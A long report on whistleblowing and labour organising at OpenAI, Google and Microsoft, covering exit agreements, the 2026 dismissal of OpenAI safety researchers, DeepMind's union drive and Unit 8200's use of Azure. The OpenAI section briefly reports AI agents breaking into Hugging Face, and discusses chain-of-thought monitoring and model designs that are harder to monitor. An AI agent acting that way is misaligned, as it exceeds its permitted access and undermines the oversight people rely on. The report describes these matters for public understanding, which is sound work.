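Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He refused to sign the exit agreement, risking vested equity that Sayidali and colleagues put at nearly $2 million. Because he had not promised to keep the agreement secret, he was free to confirm that OpenAI had asked him to sign it, and his public account supported Vox's first article on 17 May.

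The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. On 22 May Vox published company documents that gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel units or block their sale, and Altman's signature was on some of them. The documents made his claim of ignorance harder to believe, although executives do sign long legal papers without reading every clause. On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel any vested units. It also released them from their non-disparagement clauses, except where the clause bound both sides.

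The reversal had taken six days. OpenAI may well be right that it never cancelled anyone's units, but a threat of this size can keep people quiet without being carried out. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, attribute the reversal to press coverage and say the law helped little. There were some legal arguments against the clause. In 2023, for example, the National Labor Relations Board had ruled that employers could not offer ordinary employees severance agreements with broad non-disparagement terms. But an employee with a week to decide would have risked most of their savings by relying on such an argument, and OpenAI backed down before a court considered it.

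Kokotajlo's later comments suggest what the agreements had held back. He told Fortune (2024) that staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect", and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was fit to publish. He also suspected that other safety researchers had left for similar reasons, though he could not speak for all of them. These are one former employee's views, and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, but they concern how the company made decisions and would not help a competitor.

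### "A Right to Warn"

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. Only seven gave their names. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues", as quoted in The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*. Ordinary whistleblower law did not help because, as in the case of the engineer with the pendant alarms, much of what worried them was legal.

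They asked AI companies to accept four principles, which VCPost's *Former OpenAI Workers Issue Stark Warning* (2024) summarises. A company that accepted them would:

- not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay;
- set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
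- support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also speak to the public as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed", in the words quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

OpenAI had already given up much of what the first principle forbids. The fourth principle is the most demanding, since it would protect an employee who took internal documents to a newspaper, which the general law does very little to protect. A company could reasonably ask who decides when the other processes have failed. The signatories answered that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed, but should be free to go to the public until then. OpenAI responded that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and that its staff already had an anonymous hotline. A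 hotline run by the company does not meet the second principle, which requires a channel that also reaches regulators and independent experts.

Platformer complained that the signatories called the company reckless without offering many details. That is a fair criticism of the letter as evidence, because readers learned about the contracts but almost nothing about any particular AI system. It is less persuasive as a criticism of the signatories, since they were asking for protection so that they could provide details, and six of them did not feel able to sign their names.

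### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about the company's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any SEC reward. An SEC rule forbids companies to impede reports to the agency.

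The OpenAI complaint was simpler than Frances Haugen's, in which her lawyers had turned complaints about a news feed into allegations that Facebook misled investors. OpenAI's contracts were themselves the alleged offence, so the whistleblowers did not have to show that an AI system was dangerous or that the company had lied about it. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit process. This reply covered people who left after the change, but it did not address whether the earlier agreements had kept anyone from going to the authorities.

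Senator Schatz (2024) and other senators also wrote to OpenAI about its safety and employment practices, asking whether it would honour a promise to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research. In a letter that August, summarised by Longterm Wiki, another senator requested records of changes to the non-disclosure agreements, of employees' requests to make disclosures and of any SEC investigation. The last two requests were well chosen, because if staff had asked for permission to speak to a regulator and OpenAI had refused, its files would show that it had applied the agreements in practice.

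### Three safety researchers

The three people OpenAI dismissed around 1 October 2026 were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of how its AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had brought in METR to examine what happened, and Korbak was METR's technical point of contact.

Korbak and Balesni also worked on whether people can monitor what an AI model is doing. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or another program can read it and may notice, for example, that a model is planning to cheat on a test. The method fails if the written reasoning stops reflecting what the model is actually doing, or if a new design moves more of the reasoning into internal numbers that nobody can read. Balesni was trying to get several AI companies to commit to avoiding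 such designs. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had also coined the term "pacing", which became popular through Pacing the Frontier, a petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees.

METR published its report on 26 August. By then, dozens of members of Congress, led by Representative Greg Casar of Texas, were questioning OpenAI. The company answered them on 31 August, and two days later Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) described the answer as insufficient. In a follow-up letter to the company, Casar notes that OpenAI had referred the members to assessments by METR and by Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Contact between OpenAI's staff and such organisations soon became central to the dispute over the dismissals.

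On 1 September the news site The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that had raised security concerns. Someone had apparently leaked information about model designs that are harder to monitor. OpenAI was still promising to be more open with evaluators. On 12 September Altman called giving them "employee-like access" a great idea, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, which Koch (2026) wrote with two other advocates. Later that month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that committed AI companies to working with an independent auditor or evaluator. Koch places the dismissals two days later.

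### The two accounts

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal broke the news that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relays the newspaper's report that the company suspected them of passing information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said in a statement that day that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

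On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their reply, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They deny being the source for The Information's article and say it damaged their work, because they were trying to negotiate limits on those very designs. They also deny working with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. In addition, each of them faced a different accusation.

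Korbak said OpenAI told him in a meeting, but not in writing, that he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The researchers say in their letter that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation. They say Korbak tried to follow the rules as they stood at the time.

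Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". In the letter, the researchers say that he discussed his work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. By their account, he did send documents outside the company, so the disagreement is over whether what remained in them was still sensitive and whether he had permission to share it.

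On the surface, Wang's case had nothing to do with evaluators. She said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the executive had given her access to help with recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she later asked. The executive's messages appeared in the same inbox as her own, and when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she reported it to the executive within minutes. OpenAI should have records of her request to the IT department and of when she reported the mistake, so this is probably the easiest of the three accounts to check.

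OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. It did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, or say what any of the three had done.

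The accounts are closer than they first appear. If Korbak remembers his meeting correctly, OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, which the company could also describe as mishandling sensitive information. They differ most over the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say that the policies were still changing and that behaviour nobody had minded in September became a reason for dismissal in October. OpenAI could do much to settle this by publishing the policy that applied in August and September, with its dates, without revealing anything about its models.

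### Phones and disappearing messages

Later in October, the press reported that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones during its investigation. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026), the company reportedly found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) adds that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

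Disappearing messages delete themselves from both phones after a set time. Someone inspecting a phone can see that a conversation existed and that the timer was on, but cannot read expired messages. The setting is therefore very little evidence of what anyone shared. Many people use it for privacy, and safety researchers at rival organisations have plenty of ordinary reasons to talk. But a company that has just suffered a leak has reason to worry when employees with access to its model designs discuss work on an app that erases the record. The researchers also lose messages that might have shown the conversations were harmless. Arturo Béjar's deleted Signal messages caused a similar problem in the case against Meta.

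OpenAI had other reasons to worry about security. Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals came after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. A company that ignores loose handling of its most valuable designs also risks losing trade-secret protection for them. California law generally forbids employers to demand access to employees' personal accounts and messages, except when the employer reasonably believes they are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. Whether OpenAI's inspection of the phones was lawful would depend on what it suspected beforehand and how it obtained them.

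None of the general whistleblower laws fits these contacts well. METR and Redwood Research are private organisations, so the federal trade-secret immunity does not cover disclosures to them, and the loss of monitorability was not obviously a violation that California's statute would cover. The researchers' best defence may be that OpenAI had authorised what they did, so they needed no whistleblower protection. That defence also makes it awkward to call them whistleblowers, because they deny disclosing anything without permission.

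### The letter from Congress

Twenty House Democrats, again led by Casar, did call them "apparent whistleblowers" in a letter to Altman dated 29 October. Constantin reports that the letter contained 11 sets of questions, to be answered by 13 November. The members asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise that he would not dismiss employees who share safety information, and to keep a pause on OpenAI's most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

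The members' letter also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI's answer to Congress in August had not mentioned this. On the day of the new letter, OpenAI announced that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours in advance. Although an attack is easier to catch when you already know what it looked like, the result suggests that the two employees had been right to ask for better monitoring.

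Koch and the other advocates argue that OpenAI has been reluctant to disclose embarrassing facts like this: it admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until external investigators discovered it. Altman responded that the company had not been as fast as it would have liked. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The New York Times report is an exception, though it appeared only after the breach.

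It is unclear whether OpenAI answered the October letter, or whether any of the three has brought a legal claim. Individual members of Congress cannot force a company to reply; that takes a subpoena. A former employee might also settle privately or take a dispute to closed arbitration, and the public might never hear about it.

### Why motive is hard to prove

American employment is generally at will, so OpenAI could dismiss the researchers for any reason the law did not forbid. A Californian worker who sues under the state's general whistleblower law must first show that a protected report was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the worker anyway. This test is fairly generous to workers, since the report need not be the main reason for the dismissal, but it applies only if the report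 was protected.

Workers who clear that hurdle still have to show why their managers dismissed them. Timing is often the best evidence available, but it is weak here. The Hugging Face investigation gave Korbak and Balesni a reason to criticise OpenAI and regular contact with outsiders, but also sensitive information and many opportunities to mishandle it. A company might well have dismissed the same people in the same week whether it wanted to silence critics or stop leaks, and some managers may have wanted both.

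A better test is how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same things. The official explanation looks like a pretext if colleagues sent similar documents to evaluators or used disappearing messages and kept their jobs, but it would be much more convincing if OpenAI had dismissed people with no interest in safety for similar breaches. The House members' question about other dismissals covers part of this. The rest of the evidence is in personnel files, the managers' messages and the record of when and why the investigation began. A court could order OpenAI to produce these, but only after someone sued.

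An earlier dismissal looks similar. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, for allegedly leaking information. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had sent a brainstorming document about safety to three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive, and that this was normal practice at the time. He had also given the board a memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI denied dismissing him over the concerns he had raised. Balesni's defence two years later was almost the same, which suggests that OpenAI's rules on sharing research with outsiders had long been in dispute, though it does not establish which side was right in either case.

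Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to the planned launch of ChatGPT's "adult mode" and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex. She flatly denies this. The official reason here is unrelated to safety, so outsiders cannot compare it with a policy on confidential information. The evidence would be in a personnel complaint, which a company has good reasons to keep private whether or not the complaint is true. Sayidali and colleagues do not claim to know that the dismissal was retaliation. They argue that almost nobody can prove it, and that her former colleagues will have noticed this.

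OpenAI's remaining staff have to decide what to do without knowing the motive in any of these cases. An engineer who gets a call from METR cannot find out what Korbak did wrong, because OpenAI has not said, so the safest course is to say as little as possible. Evaluators depend on such conversations, particularly when the company restricts what they can examine for themselves, as it did in the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked OpenAI to keep its promise of access for evaluators and to set out clearly how employees may work with them. Clear written rules would also help the company, which could cite them if it dismissed someone else for breaking them.

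## Google: from the Project Maven petition to the DeepMind union drive

A company can easily ignore or dismiss one employee who asks awkward questions. Since 2018, thousands of Google workers have raised such questions together, first about a military contract and a censored search engine.

Organising brings out information because workers have to find out what the company is doing before they can object to it. In a large company, each person knows only part of this. One engineer may have seen unusual code, and a colleague in sales may know who the customer is. Once they compare notes, they can put a precise question to an executive in front of other staff. If the answer seems wrong, someone may send a reporter the document that contradicts it. Google's practices made this easier, since most engineers could read most of the company's code and internal documents, staff argued on very large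 mailing lists, and executives took questions at a weekly meeting.

### Project Maven

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out vehicles and other objects in drone surveillance footage. Google did not announce the contract, but employees who had heard about the work discussed it on internal mailing lists early in 2018, and Gizmodo reported on the project in March. Google said the software only flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses".

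Staff then petitioned Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology". About 4,000 people signed, according to The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract*. In April Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, debated the contract in front of staff with Meredith Whittaker, then a Google employee and a leader of the protest. Greene told employees that the deal was worth only $9 million. Emails later leaked to reporters showed that Google's sales team expected $15 million at first and as much as $250 million a year if the work grew. The protest gave Greene a reason to disclose a figure, and the leak let outsiders see how incomplete it was.

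About a dozen employees resigned. On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

About one in twenty Google employees signed the petition, and some of their colleagues thought the company should help the US armed forces. The protest changed what Google did, at least for a while, but the Pentagon carried on with other contractors. Whoever passed on the emails had little legal protection, since the contract broke no law and the recipients were journalists.

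### Dragonfly

Most Google staff learned from the press about Dragonfly, a search app the company was developing for China. Google had told only a few hundred of its roughly 88,000 employees. On 1 August 2018 The Intercept reported, based on leaked documents, that the app would block websites and searches about human rights, democracy, religion and peaceful protest.

About 1,400 employees signed a letter complaining that they lacked "the information required to make ethically-informed decisions" about their work. They wanted ordinary employees to take part in ethics reviews, and they wanted the company to share its ethical assessments of controversial projects with staff. Pichai told a company meeting that Google was not close to launching a search product in China. Someone relayed his remarks to a reporter, who posted them online before the meeting ended.

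In September The Intercept reported that a prototype of Dragonfly linked each search to the user's phone number, which would have made it easy for the authorities to trace people. Jack Poulson, a research scientist who had resigned over the project, wrote to senators about it. In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had ended the project.

Secrecy had delayed the protest but not prevented it. According to later press accounts, it had also meant that Google's privacy and security specialists, the people best able to find faults in the design, saw less of it than they normally would.

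### The dismissals of 2019

Google responded to the leaks by restricting some internal sources of information. In 2019 it introduced rules warning employees against opening documents they did not need for their jobs. That November, Pichai replaced the weekly meeting with a monthly one about products and strategy, citing a coordinated effort to share the discussions outside the company.

That month Google dismissed four engineers: Laurence Berland, Paul Duke, Rebecca Rivers and Sophie Waldman. Duke, Rivers and Waldman had opposed possible work for US Customs and Border Protection, and Berland had protested over YouTube's handling of hate speech. Google said they had repeatedly broken its data-security rules by searching for and sharing material outside the scope of their jobs, including details from colleagues' calendars. The engineers said that the material was open to all staff and that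 Google was punishing them for organising. Both accounts could be true, because Google's workers organised by looking things up in shared files.

In December Google also dismissed Kathryn Spiers, a security engineer. She had written a browser notice that reminded colleagues of their labour rights when they visited the website of a consultancy known for helping employers resist unions. Google, which had hired the consultancy, said she had misused her access to a security tool.

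A year later the NLRB's general counsel, who acts as the labour board's prosecutor, brought a complaint against Google over Berland and Spiers. In 2021 a new acting general counsel added the dismissals of the other three engineers to the complaint. The parties later settled privately, so no judge decided whether protesting about a border contract was protected.

But the case did produce information, because the judge ordered Google to hand over documents about Project Vivian, its anti-union campaign from 2018 to 2020. One of the company's employment lawyers had described the campaign's purpose as convincing employees "that unions suck". Google said it had consulted many outside advisers and decided not to use this consultancy's ideas.

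### Timnit Gebru's paper

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's research team on the ethics of AI. In 2020 she co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which argued that ever larger language models consumed too much energy, absorbed prejudice from their training text and produced fluent writing that readers could mistake for a sign of understanding. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She replied that she would plan her departure unless the company met certain conditions, including telling her who had reviewed the paper. Google said it accepted her resignation, but Gebru says Google fired her.

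Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, wrote that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before their deadline, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues disputed that Google normally enforced its review deadlines so strictly. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

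"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" appeared in March 2021, so anyone could judge its quality, but Google's review process was harder to see. In December 2020 Reuters reported, from internal messages and interviews with researchers, that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics" and had asked researchers to "strike a positive tone" in at least one paper. Readers of corporate AI research learned that a company's lawyers and publicists might have shaped it before publication.

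### Who US labour law leaves out

Gebru might have had trouble using labour law even if the NLRB had sided with her on everything else, because the National Labor Relations Act excludes supervisors. Sarah Wynn-Williams faces the same obstacle. Under the Act, a supervisor is anyone who uses their own judgement to hire, discipline, assign or direct other workers on the employer's behalf. A job title alone does not decide this, but someone who leads a research team may well qualify. The exclusion can therefore remove protection from the people who know most about how a company makes decisions.

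The act also covers protest only if it is sufficiently connected to workers' own interests. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), a paper manufacturer stopped employees from handing out a union newsletter that criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage and opposed an anti-union provision in the Texas constitution. The Supreme Court sided with the employees, holding that workers may act together on political questions that affect them as employees, even when their employer has no control over the outcome. But the Court added that at some point the connection becomes too weak for the act to apply.

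The rule that workers can lose protection by disparaging their employer's products comes from an earlier decision, usually called *Jefferson Standard* (1953). During a contract dispute, technicians at a North Carolina television station handed out leaflets calling its programmes second-rate, without mentioning the dispute. The Supreme Court upheld their dismissal for disloyalty.

A Google engineer who told a reporter that the company's image software was unfit for drone warfare would be in much the same position, unless colleagues joined in and linked the complaint to their own working conditions. Labour law therefore encourages workers to talk about how they are treated, while outsiders may care more about the product.

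The distinction mattered again in April 2024, when Google dismissed about 50 workers after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its joint contract with Amazon to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google said they had all taken part in disrupting its offices. The workers complained to the NLRB that they had been protesting about their working conditions. Microsoft employees later ran a similar campaign over Israeli military surveillance.

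### A union without recognition

Google workers in the US had already formed a permanent organisation, the Alphabet Workers Union, named after Google's parent company. It began in January 2021 with a little over 200 members and admits contractors, including some people paid to rate the answers of Google's AI. It did not seek union recognition, in which an employer accepts, voluntarily or under an order, that a union bargains for a group of its workers. The union could therefore recruit across the whole company without winning a majority anywhere, but Google has no duty to negotiate with it. Recognition is rare in the industry. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) cites official US figures showing that 3.7 percent of workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to unions, against about 10 percent elsewhere.

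Protest is more common than union membership suggests. Collective Action in Tech, a volunteer project that keeps a public database of petitions, walkouts, strikes and union drives, counted more than 100 actions in 2019, roughly three times as many as in 2018. Google features prominently in the database, partly because some 20,000 employees walked out in November 2018 over its handling of sexual harassment. The database relies on public reports, so it would miss a petition that managers answered quietly, and it is better evidence of which disputes became public than of how many took place.

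### The pledge goes and DeepMind organises

Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory DeepMind, and a colleague defended the change by arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. That April the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU), and that several had resigned over the dropped pledge and the company's Israeli contracts.

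A year later Google signed a classified AI agreement with the Pentagon that, according to The Next Web, allowed use for "any lawful purpose". Fortune (2026) reported that more than 600 employees signed a letter opposing it. Google went ahead with the agreement, although a protest had ended a smaller contract in 2018.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind to work on electricity grids, used sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after the announcement. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she resigned in October 2026, telling colleagues that racing to deploy AI agents under current conditions would "definitely be a net evil". She feared that Google's military contracts did not require enough human control over decisions to kill. Google had earlier said that Nimbus was not directed at highly sensitive or classified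 military work related to weapons or intelligence.

Liguori also made public a clause in DeepMind's employment contracts that bars researchers from ever disparaging the company. DeepMind's staff agreed to the clause when they were hired, whereas OpenAI had presented similar terms to departing employees. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes growing frustration in the London office with such restrictions. Google says it does not apply the ban to former employees and has removed it for new ones, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), but researchers also want it removed from older contracts. Steinhorn reports that the company is considering this.

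British law already prevents a contract from blocking a protected disclosure, which can be about a danger to health or safety even if nobody has broken the law. The law is less helpful to someone who simply thinks a military contract is wrong, because an opinion about the company is not a disclosure of information.

### What the union wants and how Google replied

In May 2026 the CWU and another union, Unite, asked Google to recognise them for DeepMind's London staff. Only CWU members had voted, as Fortune makes clear, although some headlines said that the workers had voted by 98 percent to unionise. Google stressed that "there has been no vote to unionize". The result shows that the members agreed with one another, but it is little evidence of what other staff think. Staff who oppose the union have said much less in public than its organisers, and a secret ballot would be the first good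 measure of how many oppose it.

The union wants DeepMind to set up an independent ethics body and let employees refuse projects on moral grounds, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The Next Web also reports two broader demands: an end to military uses of the technology and the return of the weapons pledge.

Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", according to a spokesperson quoted in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). It offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. Organisers told Steinhorn, who writes sympathetically about them, that management had also argued that unions were undemocratic.

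Google has meanwhile let a different union, Prospect, into its British offices. Since 30 October 2026, unions have had a legal right to enter workplaces to recruit, and employers that keep refusing can be fined up to £500,000 (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). Under an agreement announced three days later, Prospect may meet Google's more than 7,000 UK staff in person and online. Google said it was complying with the new law while "preserving the respectful, direct dialogue our culture is built on" (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*).

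Access gives staff from different teams a place to compare what they know, though it gives Prospect no right to bargain. The government's model terms suggest weekly visits and meetings rather than just a circulated email, according to Covington's *UK Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). If an employer and a union cannot agree on access, the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent tribunal for disputes between unions and employers, decides the terms.

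### How British recognition works

On 12 November 2026 the CWU and Unite applied to the same committee to order Google to recognise them at DeepMind. The process has five main steps:

1. The union asks the employer in writing. The employer has ten working days to reply and, if it is willing to negotiate, another 20 to reach an agreement, which the two sides can extend.
2. If that fails, the union applies to the committee. At least 10 percent of the proposed bargaining unit, the group of workers it wants to represent, must already be members. The employer has five working days to respond and to supply a list of everyone in the unit.
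3. If the committee accepts the application, the two sides try to agree on who belongs in the unit. The committee decides if they cannot.
4. The committee can order recognition without a ballot if more than half of the unit are union members. Otherwise it holds one, and the union needs a majority of the votes cast.
5. If the union wins, the employer must bargain over pay, hours and holidays. If it loses, it cannot apply again for three years.

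The unions' chances improved in April 2026. According to *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), a notice from the committee, unions no longer have to show in advance that most workers are likely to support them, or win the votes of 40 percent of the whole unit. If 500 people vote in a unit of 1,200, a union with 260 votes now wins, whereas it would have needed 480 under the old rule.

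Fortune put the DeepMind unit at around 1,000 staff, while Steinhorn gives 1,200. In a unit of 1,000, the unions need 100 members to apply and 501 to win without a ballot. In a unit of 1,200, they need 120 and 601. Google's list of staff should settle the figure. *Statutory Recognition*, the committee's guide for applications received since 30 October, requires Google to give the names and job categories of everyone who was in the unit on the day the application arrived. The unit cannot then grow, so Google could not dilute the unions' support by hiring, as A&O Shearman's *Lowering the bar* points out.

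A ballot is likely but not automatic. On 1 December, less than three weeks after the application, Steinhorn wrote that staff would be voting "soon", without giving a date. The committee normally takes up to ten working days just to decide whether to accept an application, and the unit must be settled before any vote. A&O Shearman reports that recognition cases last about 22 weeks on average, which would mean a result around the middle of April 2027.

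Some cases take much longer. The CWU applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025, and the committee did not declare until June 2026 that the union was not entitled to recognition (Central Arbitration Committee, *Recognition Decision*, 2026). The CWU and Unite have also applied to the committee about Google before, following a campaign that began after the company's 2023 layoffs (Central Arbitration Committee, *CAC Outcome*, 2025). The three-year bar would apply only if the committee had accepted that application and it covered substantially the same workers.

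The committee lists each application on its website, publishes its decisions and generally holds hearings in public. Outsiders may therefore learn how DeepMind is organised and what Google says about its staff, but not how the Pentagon uses Google's models.

### A right to know or a right to refuse

The Dragonfly letter asked mainly for information, while DeepMind's union asks mainly for a right to refuse. Google is not obliged to negotiate about either. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's management says bargaining covers holiday pay and hours, not which contracts or technologies employees work on. This largely matches what the committee can impose, though that also includes bargaining over pay in general. But the law sets only a minimum, and Brightmine's *Statutory trade union recognition (1)* explains that an employer and a union can agree to bargain over other matters. The unions could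 therefore win a right of refusal if they had enough leverage.

Recognition would give a union some rights to information. British employers must give a recognised union the information it needs to bargain, and the Central Arbitration Committee hears complaints when they don't. The duty covers only subjects on which the employer recognises the union, and it excludes information that the employer received in confidence or whose disclosure would endanger national security or seriously harm the business. A union that bargained over pay could use this duty to request salary data, but not to obtain a classified contract.

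Employees also have an option without a union. In a British company with at least 50 employees, 2 percent of the workforce, or 15 people if that is more, can ask for a formal arrangement under which managers inform and consult staff representatives. By default, the arrangement covers the likely development of the business, which might include a decision to sell more to armed forces. Managers can require the representatives to keep information confidential and can withhold anything whose disclosure would seriously harm the company.

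To use a right to refuse work in practice, employees would need some right to know what the work is for. An engineer asked to build targeting software can see its purpose, but most DeepMind researchers improve general models such as Gemini, which Google then sells to schools, banks and the Pentagon, so they have no separate military project to decline. To be useful to them, an agreement would have to make managers disclose the intended customers and uses before assigning work, and let someone independent check those disclosures. The proposed ethics body could do this and, if its terms allowed, publish its findings so that the public could learn from them too.

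The unions' leverage comes from how hard the staff are to replace. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind has not laid anyone off in years and worries about losing researchers, and Liguori argues that AI companies could not withstand a strike, though she does not think one is close. British law protects strikes only when the dispute is mainly about matters such as employees' terms, conditions and duties. A strike for the right to decline military work would probably qualify, but one to make Google cancel the Pentagon contract might not, which gives the unions a legal reason to start by asking for the right to decline.

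## Microsoft: leaked documents and a staff campaign over Israeli military surveillance

Google's workers objected mainly to what the company had agreed to sell, but at Microsoft the harder question was how a customer used a service after buying it. Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence agency, stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing platform. Microsoft said it had not known about this. In September 2025, seven weeks after journalists published the story, Microsoft cut off some of the services involved. By then it had dismissed several workers who had campaigned against its business with the Israeli military.

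### What Unit 8200 kept on Azure

The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published their joint investigation on 6 August 2025. The reporters spoke to 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*.

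Unit 8200's own servers had room only for the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the company's headquarters. Microsoft engineers then worked with Sariel's staff to build a separate, customised area within Azure that the unit could use from its bases. With the added space, the unit began storing the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank. Several Israeli sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour".

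The extra storage also let officers listen to what someone had said before coming under suspicion. Previously, the unit had to pick out a person before it could keep their calls. The unit usually kept recordings for about a month and could keep them longer if needed (IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Cloud Used by Israel's Unit 8200 for Palestinian Surveillance*). The Guardian reported that officers planning an airstrike in a crowded area used the system to examine calls made by people nearby. One intelligence officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone in the West Bank without a good enough reason, it looked for an excuse in the recordings. Other sources said the system had saved Israeli lives by picking up planned attacks.

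The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, enough for about 200 million hours of audio. But dozens of army units bought cloud services from Microsoft, and the documents do not show how much of this data belonged to Unit 8200. A later Guardian report, summarised in Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*, gave a figure of up to 8,000 terabytes.

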